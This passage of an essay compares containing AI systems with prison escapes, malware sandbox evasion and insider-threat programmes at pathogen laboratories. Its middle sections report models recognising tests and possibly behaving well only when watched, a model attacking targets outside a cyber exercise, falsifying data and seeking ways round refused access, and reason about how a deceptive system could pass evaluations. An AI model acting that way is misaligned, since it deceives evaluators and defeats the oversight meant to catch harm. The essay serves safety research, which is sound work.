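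Sweat spent 85 nights out of his cell, preparing the route. Officers should have checked on him more than 400 times in that period, and a single proper check would have exposed the plot. If each of 400 checks had independently had only a 1% chance of being done properly, the chance of missing him every time would have been 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 2%. It is therefore much more likely that a habit of assuming the shape in the bed was a prisoner had spread through the night shifts and made all the checks fail together. Staff also missed the damage to the two cells when they inspected them.

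More than 1,000 officers searched for three weeks. One of them shot Matt dead, and another shot and captured Sweat two days later. The search cost $23 million in overtime, about forty times as much as the repairs to the prison. The corrections department suspended a dozen employees, including the superintendent. Courts sentenced Mitchell to up to seven years in prison and Palmer to six months in jail.

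Human error, the usual explanation for laboratory infections, only partly explains the Clinton escape. Unlike a microbe, the two prisoners were looking for lapses, and they had months to collect them. The unsearched bag, the friendly officer and the careless counts might each have done no harm in a prison where nobody was trying to combine them. But without those lapses, the plan would have failed within days. Mistakes and planning each made the other more effective, so it makes little sense to ask what share of the escape was due to each.

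The long preparation gave the prison hundreds of chances to stop the escape with almost no effort. The prison also had a warning from 2003, when two other murderers escaped in similar circumstances from Elmira, another maximum-security prison in New York. BTPM's *Inspector General finds persistent security lapses at Clinton-Dannemora, other state prisons* (2018) reports that the same office still found security failures at Clinton and elsewhere after the escape.

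### New Orleans, 2025

On 16 May 2025, ten men escaped from the Orleans Justice Center, a New Orleans jail, through a gap in a cell wall. They left a note on the wall that read "To Easy LoL". According to AP's *New Orleans sheriff indicted after investigation into brazen jailbreak*, jail staff did not notice the escape for more than seven hours.

Staff had let routines lapse here too. WBRZ's *State audit claims New Orleans Parish Sheriff's Office's failures contributed* reports that they made only 2,700 of the 9,072 security checks required that week, or about 30%. Deputies had to look at every inmate at least once every half-hour, or 14 times in seven hours. If each check had independently had a 30% chance of happening, the chance of skipping all 14 would have been 0.7¹⁴, or about 0.7%. Either the skipped checks were clustered, or deputies made some of the 14 and saw nothing. Clustering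 seems likely, because nobody had filled in the inspection form for that part of the jail on either shift the day before or on the first shift that morning.

Short staffing was one reason. The number of inmates rose by 46.6% between January 2022 and December 2025, while the number of people watching them rose by 2.6%. But according to Newsday, federal monitors, who had overseen the jail for years, wrote that neither a shortage of staff nor poor training could justify breaking the jail's policies. They had also warned of a steep rise in "internal escapes" over the previous two years. A biosafety officer would want to study near misses like these.

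The insider's role was less clear than at Clinton. A jail worker, Sterling Williams, shut off the water to the cell without the required work order, which made the escape possible. ABC News' *New Orleans jail worker gets 2.5 years in prison* (2026) reports that he pleaded guilty to malfeasance and was sentenced in October 2026 to two and a half years in prison. His lawyer says he knew nothing of the plan, and the state dropped its charges that he had aided the escape. An employee who skips a procedure can help a prisoner as much as one who helps on purpose, and vetting staff for loyalty would not prevent skipped procedures. Investigators may never establish whether an employee meant to help.

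Police caught all ten men, the last after almost five months. The sheriff, who lost re-election, has pleaded not guilty to 30 charges over her management of the jail. Six months after the escape, the state's attorney general told Axios that she knew of new locks and hinges in only one of the jail's 24 housing units (*Unclear what's changed since New Orleans' historic jailbreak*, 2025).

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

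Prison officers can put themselves in a prisoner's place. Prisoners as a class are no cleverer than their guards, so an experienced officer could have thought of most of their plans. AI systems already find software flaws that the software's own developers missed, and they work much faster than people. Sweat's preparations lasted through more than 400 scheduled checks. An AI agent might finish its preparations between two checks. Its operator would then lose the main advantage that the guards at Clinton had and wasted, which was repeated chances to discover the plan.

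A prisoner also has only one body, so an honest count will reveal his escape. Most prisoners can do little outside while they are locked up, though a few crime bosses have ruled from their cells. After an escape, police have one person to find, and they usually succeed. Peterson (2024), in *Catch 'em if you can*, found a recapture rate of more than 91% among 610 American escapees, and California says that only 12 of its escapees from the past 25 years are still at large. A prison system can tolerate occasional escapes because it can reverse nearly all of them. If a copy of an AI model's weights leaves a company's servers, the original remains, so a count would not reveal the escape, and nobody can be sure of having found every copy.

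Punishment keeps many prisoners in place. Most of California's conservation camps have no fence, so leaving is relatively easy. The California Office of the Inspector General says few people leave because they don't want to lose the freedom and training that the camps offer. Anyone who leaves also risks more time inside, and the federal escapers received an average of 12 months. It is unclear what could deter an AI system in the same way. Ending a run penalizes a system only if it is trying to finish something, and the outcomes of earlier runs can't deter a model that has no information about them.

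California's officials say most escapees leave because of a family emergency or a troubled relationship. Staff who hear of such a problem may move the prisoner behind a fence or arrange a family visit. Perhaps the nearest equivalent for an AI agent is a task it cannot complete inside its sandbox, which its operators can also anticipate.

Finally, prisons sort the people they hold. California permanently bars prisoners from its camps and other open facilities if they have tried to escape from a secure prison or talked of escaping. This works because prisoners differ, and most are willing to stay. A company running thousands of copies of one model cannot separate the trustworthy copies from the rest. If one copy breaks out of its sandbox, the others will probably do the same when they meet the same obstacle, so the company has to treat the first escape as evidence about all of them.

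## Does good behaviour in a test predict behaviour outside it? The record of malware sandboxes

A company that cannot sort the copies of its AI model has to judge the model as a whole, and does so mainly by testing. Laboratories also depend on tests, which work well for them because a microbe in a culture dish behaves the same whether or not anyone is studying it.

Suppose a laboratory treats a large stock of virus to kill it, picks 300 vials at random and finds live virus in none of them. If 1% of the vials were still infectious, this would happen only about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. The laboratory can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the vials are infectious, and testing more vials would make it more confident.

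This reasoning assumes that the vials in the test are like the vials outside it, which random selection ensures. Random selection doesn't help with a system that can recognise a test. Three hundred clean results show only how the system behaves when it detects a test, and another 3,000 would only measure that behaviour more precisely.

### What a malware sandbox is for

Malware analysts have dealt with this difficulty for many years. They often can't learn what a suspicious program does by reading its code, because malware authors scramble it to prevent this. So analysts run the program in a sandbox and record which files it changes, which other programs it starts and which computers it contacts. They use this record to decide whether the program is malicious and, if so, which family of malware it belongs to.

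Some malicious programs check for signs that they are being analysed. If they find any, they do something harmless or nothing at all, so the analyst records no harmful behaviour.

Maffia, Nisi and colleagues (2021), in *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques*, measured how many programs make such checks. They ran 183,340 Windows programs in a system that watched for 53 known kinds of check. The system gave false answers to checks that would have exposed it, because a program that detected it might have stopped before making any others. The team collected 20,000 malware samples from each year from 2016 to 2020. Of those that ran, 32.0% made at least one check in 2016, 29.8% in 2018 and 40.4% in 2020.

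In the study, 8.4% of harmless programs made the same checks, so a check is only moderate evidence of malice. The chance that a program making a check is malicious also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all programs that are malicious. With the 2020 figure and a base rate of 1%, that chance is only about 4.6%.

In *A Systematical and Longitudinal Study of Evasive Behaviors in Windows Malware* (2022), Galloro, Polino and colleagues checked 45,375 malware samples from 2010 to 2019 for 92 evasion techniques. They found that the share of evasive samples rose by only 12% over the decade, although the techniques changed a good deal.

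### Why the estimates differ

Other estimates vary widely. According to Maffia and colleagues, Bayer and colleagues found checks in 0.03% of 901,294 samples in 2009, but they counted only checks aimed at their own sandbox. Branco and colleagues looked for any virtual machine check in 2012 and found one in 81.4% of 883 samples. Chen and colleagues used a stricter standard in 2008, comparing each program's behaviour with and without analysis tools. They found that 40% of 6,900 samples behaved less maliciously when the tools were present.

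*Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023) gives a range of 40% to 80% in recent work. At the top end, the software company VMware's review of 2019 malware, *2019*, reports evasion in 90% of samples. Its definition of evasion includes compressing or encrypting a program to get it past security software, which doesn't require the program to recognise anything.

The figures from Maffia and colleagues are probably the most useful, because the sample is large and the definition is clear. They could be too low, since the system detected only publicly known checks and would have missed new ones. They could also be too high, because a program can make a check and then carry on regardless of the result. The team found that the four most common checks made no difference to what a program did about 92% of the time, and left those checks out of the totals.

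### From the sandbox to real machines

How badly a test misleads the people relying on it matters more than how many programs check for a sandbox. Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, measured this for detectors that learn to recognise malware from records of its behaviour. Detectors trained on sandbox records caught about 95% of malware in other sandbox records, while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless programs. On records from real computers, they caught about 17%.

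Evasion accounts for only part of the drop. The malware on real computers had already got past simpler defences, so it was harder to recognise, and allowing for this alone lowers the 95% to about 60%. Sandbox records of related programs also resemble each other too closely, so a detector trained on them learns details that don't hold elsewhere. Many evasive programs stopped early in the sandbox, so the detectors learned to treat a very short record as a sign of malware. On real computers the same programs kept running, so that sign was missing.

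Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues found in *When Malware Changed Its Mind* that malware's behaviour varies a great deal even among real computers. They studied 7.6 million runs on 5.4 million machines. The number of actions a program took varied about six times as much across machines for malware as for harmless programs. Some of this variation had nothing to do with hiding. One worm, for example, took a particular step only on machines where it needed to.

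An analyst therefore learns little from a single sandbox run, but can learn much more from a few runs on different machines. File names from three machines covered 90% of a program's runs on average, and going beyond four machines added little. Even if an AI company's models never try to deceive anyone, the company may well learn more from testing a model in four quite different settings than from testing it a thousand times in one.

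### A contest between people

When analysts make a sandbox look more like an ordinary computer, malware authors look for the differences that remain. If analysts run a program in two environments and compare the results, authors try to make it behave harmlessly in both. When researchers publish a list of the checks that malware uses to detect sandboxes, analysts can defend against those checks, but less skilled authors can copy them. *PFUZZER*, by Bottura, D'Elia and Querzoni, describes malware that responds to its surroundings as probably the longest-standing challenge for automatic analysis. Analysts still rely mainly on manual work to find behaviour that appears only under particular conditions.

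Malware's checks for virtual machines became less common between 2016 and 2020, which also helped analysts. Maffia and colleagues suggest that this was because companies had moved their real servers onto virtual machines, so malware that avoided them would have missed real victims. AI companies, which usually try to make tests look like real use, could also make real use look more like the tests.

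Malware detects a sandbox using checks that its author wrote in advance, based on guesses about what a sandbox would look like. The program doesn't work out for itself that it is being studied, so it meets the criterion of modelling its confinement only when considered together with its author. If analysts hide the clue that a check looks for, the program will keep missing it until the author writes a new version. An AI system, by contrast, might notice a clue that nobody had thought of, including the people who built the test.

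### Can AI systems recognise a test?

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, credit Needham and colleagues (2025) with the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. Needham and colleagues showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked them to classify each one. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. People scored 0.92 overall.

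Li and colleagues, who include researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the transcripts and questions differ.

These scores measure what a model can do when asked. They don't show whether it would have thought about the matter unprompted. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that they also don't show whether the model recognised the test while it was doing the original task. The scores also depend on how the question is worded. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 classed at most 5% of a set of coding benchmark transcripts as tests when asked about the motivation behind them, but more than 89%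 when asked about their origin.

Even with a score of 0.89 at recognising tests, a deceptive system could not reliably behave well in them without also behaving well in much of real use. Suppose the strength of its suspicion that it is being tested follows one bell curve in tests and another of equal width in real use. To behave well in 99% of tests, it would have to treat almost anything slightly suspicious as a test, so it would also behave well in about 72% of real use. At a score of 0.95, this falls to about 50%. Imperfect recognition therefore limits the harm a cautious deceiver can do, though one real opportunity may be enough.

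Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers can also check it for unprompted mentions of being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of Apollo's samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's figure was 50.6%.

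Models can recognise a test without saying so in writing, so counting the times they mention it gives only a lower bound on how often they recognise one. Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5's awareness of being tested as significant and not always verbalised. It also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 seems largely able to distinguish tests from real use in its internal representations.

*Evaluation awareness* is now an ordinary concern for people who assess models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) notes that the International AI Safety Report lists it as a key development of the past year. It also reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. Anthropic said it withheld Claude Haiku 4.5's full results from three extreme scenarios, one of them about blackmail, because the model recognised the scenarios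 (quoted in Willison, 2025).

### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model that recognises a test may behave just as it would have otherwise. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reports that Sheshadri and colleagues compared how often 25 models complied with requests when they had reason to think someone was watching and when they did not. The gap was above 1% in only five of them. The same paper cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that awareness in a model's written reasoning has little effect on what the model does. Anthropic reports only modest effects in Claude Sonnet 5 so far.

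There is also evidence that a model's awareness of being tested can affect its behaviour. Researchers can sometimes find a pattern in a model's internal activity that corresponds to recognising a test, and then suppress it, a method called steering. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in some cases became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) states that awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

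The small average effects are reassuring about the models in these studies, but they are weak evidence about how a dangerous model would behave. A model with no harmful behaviour to hide has no reason to act differently in a test, even if it easily recognises one. Evaluators want to know how often a harmful system would behave well in tests, and they can't learn that from a survey of mostly harmless systems.

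Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified errors in the simulation. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly believes are fake, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. The institute was still investigating this when OpenAI published the card.

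### What a clean result is worth

The value of a clean result depends on how often a harmful system would have produced one. Let *q* be the probability that a harmful system behaves well in the test, and suppose for now that a safe system always does. By Bayes' rule,

odds of harm after a clean result = odds of harm before × *q*

A clean result therefore multiplies the odds that the system is harmful by *q*. The table starts from odds of one to nine, which is a 10% chance.

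| *q* | Odds divided by | Chance of harm after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5.3% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 9.1% |
| 0.99 | 1.01 | 9.9% |

Repeating the test helps only if the results are independent. Suppose that 80% of harmful systems would recognise every test of a certain kind and behave well, while the other 20% would recognise none and pass each one half the time. The probability *q* that a harmful system passes a single test is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The probability that it passes 20 tests is about 0.8, so the chance of harm after 20 passes is 8.2%, and further tests of this kind would barely lower it. An evaluator who treated the 20 results as independent would calculate 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12 and put the chance of harm at 1.3%.

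Safe systems also fail sometimes, through clumsiness or misunderstanding, so a harmful system that is trying to look good may pass more often than a safe one. If a harmful system passes with probability *q* and a safe one with probability *s*, a clean result multiplies the odds of harm by *q*/*s*. With *q* at 0.99 and *s* at 0.9, a clean result slightly raises the chance of harm, from 10% to 10.9%.

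METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, raised a similar worry in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had run in the same setup. This partly reassured METR, because OpenAI had also noticed and reported bad behaviour, which suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. METR wrote that if later models showed far fewer faults, it could become more concerned that they had learned to evade detection.

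Astra came out about ten weeks later and showed far fewer faults in tests. In one of Apollo's tasks, Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour, mostly because the reasoning was shorter. Better training would explain the drop in falsification, but so would better recognition of tests. Apollo concluded that, given Astra's awareness of being tested and the short time available, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

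### What developers can do that jailers cannot

AI developers have ways of lowering *q* that prison governors don't. They can restart the same system from the same moment as often as they like, change one detail of what it sees, and examine its internal activity.

Rerunning a test helps most when the system can't recognise it. Suppose a harmful model misbehaves on only 1% of occasions. One unrecognisable test has a *q* of 0.99 and is almost useless, but the probability of passing 300 of them is about 0.05, the same as for the vials of virus. The reasoning that works in a laboratory would therefore work here too if the tests were disguised well enough.

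Such disguise seems possible, at least for some models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. None could reliably distinguish the test runs from real use, and no sabotage was confirmed. But UK AISI warns that a sophisticated model might sabotage research only when it is confident of success. In that case, running 300 tests would be no more informative than running one if none offered a good opportunity for sabotage.

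OpenAI went further by building tests from real work. It took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to AI agents, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had each model produce that turn with simulated tools. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. Astra also mentioned being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol, so awareness of the test might have explained the improvement. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This rules out stated awareness as the main explanation, but Astra could still have recognised the tests without saying so.

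Researchers can test whether a model's stated belief drives its behaviour by editing the evidence in the record and rerunning the model from that point, which is impossible with a human prisoner. Anthropic did this with a model that had attacked real systems while repeatedly stating that it believed it was in a simulation. The model still took offensive actions when the edited record made it clearer that the systems were real, which suggests that the stated belief was not the main reason for the attacks.

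Steering is harder to interpret, because suppressing one pattern may disturb others. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a check on a model that researchers had trained to add a particular kind of note to its computer code during tests but not in real use. Steering the model towards real use made it add the notes less often. This is good evidence that the method can work, but a deliberately trained habit may be easier to expose than one that arose by itself.

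Malware analysts can also rerun a program, alter its surroundings and take it apart, yet some malware still evades them. AI developers don't face a hostile author who rewrites the system between tests, but their own training can have a similar effect. If a company keeps adjusting a model until it passes a test, the model may learn to recognise the test. OpenAI tried to avoid this by building some of its tests after Astra's training had finished. In one of them, the model met a restriction, such as a refusal of access, in the middle of a task. Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Astra's 19% is a poor result, but it shows that the test can still catch this fault.

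Outside evaluators can do much less. Li and colleagues note that such evaluators cannot inspect the internal activity of the leading closed models, and METR argues that nobody can rule out learned evasion without deep access to a company's systems. Apollo had access to Astra for three days and could read its reasoning on two of those days.

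## Can something be contained that must be given access? Insider-threat programmes and the theft of pathogens

Even if tests can't settle whether an AI model is safe, its developer has to decide what it can access. A prison can keep inmates away from almost everything of value, but a company that wants an AI agent to do its accounts has to give the agent access to them. In this respect the agent is more like an employee than a prisoner. Laboratories that hold dangerous microbes have the same problem with their staff, who can't study anthrax without handling it.

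### Two sets of rules for one vial

Anthrax bacteria in an American laboratory are subject to two sets of rules. Biosafety rules set the cabinets and airflow for the bacteria's biosafety level, and are designed to contain a microbe that cannot plan its escape. Biosecurity rules require locks, an inventory and a check on everyone who may open the freezer, because one of those people might plan to steal the bacteria.

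Biosafety and biosecurity are usually compatible. A locked door, for example, keeps out both thieves and visitors who might infect themselves. But someone who finds an old tube and sterilises it without telling anyone has removed a hazard and created a security problem, because nobody can show that the tube wasn't stolen. Of the ten losses of dangerous agents that American laboratories reported in 2014, six were samples that staff had thrown away by mistake while following the correct biosafety procedures, according to reports to Congress that the CDC (2017) released.

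Reporting causes more friction, because a biosafety officer wants people to own up to spills without fear, whereas an investigator looking for a thief has to treat everyone with access as a possible suspect. American laboratories report accidents and suspected thefts on the same federal form. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) surveyed 21 laboratories for *Entities' Experiences and Perceptions of Reporting the Theft, Loss, or Release* (2018), and eight named fear of the consequences as an actual or potential obstacle to reporting. One commenter asked the government to "decriminalize" the process, because it seemed to presume guilt. If an AI company sends every incident report straight to its security department, engineers may stop reporting their own configuration mistakes.

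### No thefts and hundreds of releases

The Federal Select Agent Program, run jointly by the US health and agriculture departments, regulates work with the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, including anthrax, Ebola and ricin. It defines theft as taking material without authorisation, loss as failing to account for it, and release as a worker's exposure to it or its escape past the primary barriers. The programme's counts for five years follow, with the 2020 figures taken from its *Report to Congress* (2021).

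| Year | Thefts | Losses | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0 | 13 | 158 |
| 2021 | 0 | 8 | 177 |
| 2022 | 0 | 6 | 170 |
| 2023 | 0 | 8 | 215 |
| 2024 | 0 | 9 | 273 |
| Total | 0 | 44 | 993 |

The earlier reports, which go back to 2003, don't contain a confirmed theft either. Anyone who relied on the table alone would spend the whole budget on preventing accidents and none on preventing theft.

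The releases are less alarming than they look. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, none of the 273 releases in 2024 made anyone ill, and 190 came from laboratories outside the programme. Most of these laboratories test samples from patients or animals, and their staff may find out what a sample contains only after handling it on an open bench. The number of reports also depends on how well people know the rules. Reports of all kinds rose from 71 in 2007 to 243 in 2009, and the CDC attributes the growth over time to greater awareness of the duty to report.

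Most of the losses turn out to be record-keeping errors. These explained eight of the nine losses in 2024, and the laboratory recovered the material in the other case. Of the 28 possible losses between 2003 and 2006, twelve involved shipments that had never been sent in full, ten were inventory discrepancies, and three involved infected mice, which investigators believed other mice had eaten or staff had sterilised along with the bedding. Another was a package that went missing on its way into the United States. The FBI traced it to Belgium, where somebody had incinerated it.

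### Why a count of zero proves little

The zero includes only thefts that somebody noticed, and microbes are unusually easy to steal undetected. Stolen diamonds or plutonium would be missing from the inventory, but a thief can leave the vial, take a trace of the live culture and grow more from it, so the inventory will still be correct. Copying a computer file also leaves the original in place.

In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Bunn and Sagan (2014) reviewed what security specialists have learned from thefts and sabotage by insiders, mainly to help nuclear facilities. In every theft of nuclear material, such as plutonium or enriched uranium, where the circumstances are known, the thief was an insider or had help from one. In the other cases, they note, somebody took bulk material covertly and nobody knew it was missing.

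The absence of detected thefts since 2003 is weak evidence that none occurred, because nobody knows what share of thefts laboratories notice. If they noticed one in ten, there would be about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that 20 thefts had all gone unnoticed. If they noticed nine in ten, even two thefts would both go unnoticed only 1% of the time, and the lack of detected thefts would be very reassuring.

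Investigations can't settle whether a missing vial was stolen, because the records can look the same either way. When a laboratory can't find a vial and there is no sign of a crime, poor record-keeping is usually the most plausible explanation, but it would also seem the most plausible after a careful theft. In 2013 one laboratory lost a vial of Guanarito virus, which causes a haemorrhagic fever. Its own police department and the FBI investigated at length and found no criminal intent, but that didn't establish what had happened to the vial. In 2014 officials decided they knew the cause of all ten losses and didn't ask the FBI to look for deliberate theft in any of them.

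Laboratories may also fail to report thefts, losses or releases. The CDC was worried because 201 of 275 registered organisations had reported none in three years. HHS OIG found no evidence of under-reporting among the 21 it surveyed, but it relied partly on their own accounts.

The counts leave out attempts. Someone who considers taking a sample but decides against it after noticing a camera doesn't appear in any column. It seems unlikely that many people have stolen pathogens to use in attacks, but the evidence for this is that no known attack since 2001 has used microbes from an American laboratory, and the table adds very little to it.

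### The anthrax letters

The 2001 attack would not have looked like a theft. In September and October that year, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The FBI suspected the scientist Steven Hatfill for several years, but the government later cleared him. By 2007 investigators had concluded that the spores came from a single batch at the Army's infectious-disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher there, had created and maintained the batch, according to the Justice Department summary quoted in the Harvard National Security Journal's *FBI Closes Amerithrax Investigation* (2010).

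Ivins took his own life in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. The Department of Justice concluded in *Justice Department and FBI Announce Formal Conclusion of Investigation* that he planned and carried out the attacks alone, but no court has tested that conclusion.

The link to the flask depended on a new kind of genetic evidence. The spores in the letters included a few rare variants. The FBI developed tests for four of these variants and ran them on samples from laboratories that held the same strain. Ivins's flask, known as RMR-1029, contained all four.

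In 2011 a National Research Council committee reviewed the scientific evidence and found it weaker than the Justice Department had suggested. The results were consistent with the flask being the source but didn't prove it, because the same variants might have arisen independently in another culture. The way the FBI had collected its samples also limited what statistical analysis could show. The committee concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The FBI and the Justice Department replied the same day that their case rested on the whole investigation, including evidence such as Ivins's late nights in the laboratory.

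This leaves real doubt about Ivins's guilt. There is less doubt that the spores came from somebody with inside access, because only a limited number of laboratories held the strain. If the Justice Department was right, the attacker was the person officially responsible for the material, and he could take what he needed without entering a room he wasn't allowed in, even if every lock worked.

### What screening changed

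Congress quickly passed laws in 2001 and 2002 that barred certain categories of people from handling the listed agents and required the FBI to check everyone who applied. The check is an electronic search of records, which the FBI repeats at least every three years. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval.

In 2024 the checks ruled out 18 people. Seven were in the country unlawfully, six had serious criminal convictions, three were unlawful drug users, one was under indictment, and one had been ruled mentally unfit by a court or similar body. These are reasonable grounds for keeping someone away from anthrax, but they have little to do with whether that person might be planning an attack. Ivins kept his access until late 2007, years after the checks began.

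A records check could not find most of the warnings about Ivins, because they were not in the records it covers. In 2000, according to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), he was writing to a colleague about his own paranoid thoughts. Later reforms therefore tried to use what colleagues know. President Obama ordered tighter rules in 2010. Since 2012, laboratories that hold the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse have had to judge whether each person is suitable before giving them access, and to keep monitoring them afterwards. Staff are supposed to report worrying changes in one another and in themselves. In 2024, these rules covered 119 of the 230 registered organisations.

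It is hard to say how well this works. There has been one suspected attacker in several decades, so a few years without an attack would be likely under almost any system.

### Fort Detrick again, 2025

On 29 April 2025, the US health department stopped research at another Fort Detrick laboratory, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Integrated Research Facility, which studies some of the deadliest viruses. Schemmel (2025) first reported the pause for Fox News in *HHS halts work at high-risk infectious disease lab following repeated safety violations*. A department official then said that a contract researcher had poked holes in a colleague's protective equipment after a lovers' quarrel.

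The Blaze's *Vindictive researcher at high-security NIH lab risked deadly outbreak over petty dispute* quotes NIH director Jay Bhattacharya, who gave much the same account and put the incident in early March. Legal Insurrection's *HHS Officially Suspends Research at NIH High-Security Pathogen Lab* adds that the contractor lost their job, again according to the official. The DisInformation Chronicle, a newsletter, reported several such incidents and an FBI investigation, citing interviews and documents it had seen.

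The damage probably happened, since the head of the agency described it publicly, but the details are less certain. Most accounts trace back to a few officials, one of them anonymous, who also blamed the previous administration for the laboratory's safety culture, and none of this is a court finding.

If the accounts are right, the contractor targeted a particular person by making a hole in their protective suit, and knew exactly which barrier mattered. A risk assessment would normally treat such a hole as wear and tear, which occurs at a known rate and is equally likely to affect any wearer. The usual remedy of inspecting the suit before every use still helps, because a worker will find a deliberate hole as readily as an accidental one. But the inspection would have to be careful every time, since whoever made the hole could choose where to put it.

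One person's alleged act led to the closure of a whole laboratory, and Maryland's members of Congress were still asking about its future some time later, according to *Protecting U.S. Biodefense and Pandemic Preparedness*, from the Office of Rep. April McClain Delaney.

### How insider-threat programmes work

Outside laboratories, most organisations that worry about insiders worry about fraud, leaks and sabotage. *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (Cappelli, Moore and Shimeall, 2005), written for Carnegie Mellon University, sets out the usual advice. Later editions added to it, but the main parts have changed little.

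An employer first vets applicants before granting them access, checking their records more thoroughly for more sensitive jobs. It then gives each person the least access that the job requires, so a payroll clerk can see salaries but not the company's designs. Limiting access is the only part of the programme that works equally well whoever turns out to be dishonest, since nobody can misuse access they don't have. However, these limits tend to weaken over time because people gain permissions as they change jobs and rarely ask to give up the old ones.

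Separation of duties divides a sensitive action among several people. For example, one employee adds a new supplier to the accounts and another approves the payment, so stealing money through a fake supplier takes two people. Nuclear forces and some laboratories use a stricter version, the two-person rule, under which nobody may be alone with the material.

Monitoring addresses the remaining risk. The employer logs what people do with their access and looks for unusual activity, such as a clerk downloading the whole customer database at midnight. Cappelli and colleagues advise extra caution with system administrators, who can often switch off or alter the logs. A company that lets an AI coding agent maintain its monitoring software puts the agent in the same position.

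Finally, somebody has to respond to insider incidents. The third edition of the Software Engineering Institute's *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* includes a plan for handling them and tells employers to cut off computer access when someone leaves. It is easy to forget to do the same for an AI agent when its run ends, and a password issued for an hour-long run can keep working for years.

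An insider-threat programme is designed to limit the harm insiders can do and to detect it quickly, but it doesn't confine them or prevent all harm. That makes it a better model for containing a working AI agent than a prison wall, which has to let nothing through.

Much of the programme is about people, and managers look out for debts, grudges and sudden changes of mood. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* draws on some 35 years of research to argue for attention to human factors rather than a purely technological approach. An AI model has no finances or personal life for a manager to monitor, and a background check on it can only cover its earlier behaviour, most of it in tests.

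### Recurring failures

Bunn and Sagan wrote their guide as a list of worst practices because they felt that best-practice guides rarely mentioned the disasters that had made them necessary. Several of the ten lessons are about overconfidence, such as managers' assumption that serious insider problems happen elsewhere. In 1984, two of Indira Gandhi's Sikh bodyguards shot her dead, a few months after she had ordered an attack on militants in Sikhism's holiest shrine. She knew of the danger and had kept Sikh guards anyway.

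High-security organisations may be especially prone to this. A speaker at the *Insider Threats Panel* (2017), which discussed the same research, contrasted them with casinos and diamond mines, which expect their staff to steal. Casinos openly keep cameras over every table, but in an organisation with a strong sense of mission, suspecting a colleague feels disloyal. AI companies also have that sense of mission, and some of their engineers work all day with a model that is reliably helpful and polite.

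The guide also warns against assuming that background checks will solve the problem or that people will read warning signs properly. Colleagues often see the signs but explain them away, or each expects somebody else to speak up. Ivins is one of the guide's examples. Supervisors may also be reluctant to lose a productive worker, as at the Clinton prison, where Joyce Mitchell kept her job because of the tailor shop's production targets.

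Insiders know how the security works and may have helped to design it. They may also conspire, though many security plans assume a single insider. Staff break rules that get in their way, so a door that is meant to stay locked may be propped open for half the day. An organisation that relies on one measure has no defence left once an insider gets round it, and if it has thought only about prevention, it will have no plan for limiting the damage.

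Insiders' motives are often minor compared with the harm they could do. In one case that Bunn and Sagan mention, an insider detonated explosives on the steel vessel of a nuclear reactor. Many such saboteurs seem to have wanted to send management a message, not to spread radioactivity. The alleged quarrel at Fort Detrick fits this pattern. An insider with a great deal of access, whether human or artificial, can cause a catastrophe while pursuing a minor aim.

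Bunn and Sagan picked cases in which something went wrong, so their guide can show how programmes fail but not how often. A laboratory where a colleague's quiet word stopped an attack would probably never appear in such a collection.

### Ten bad actors among ten thousand

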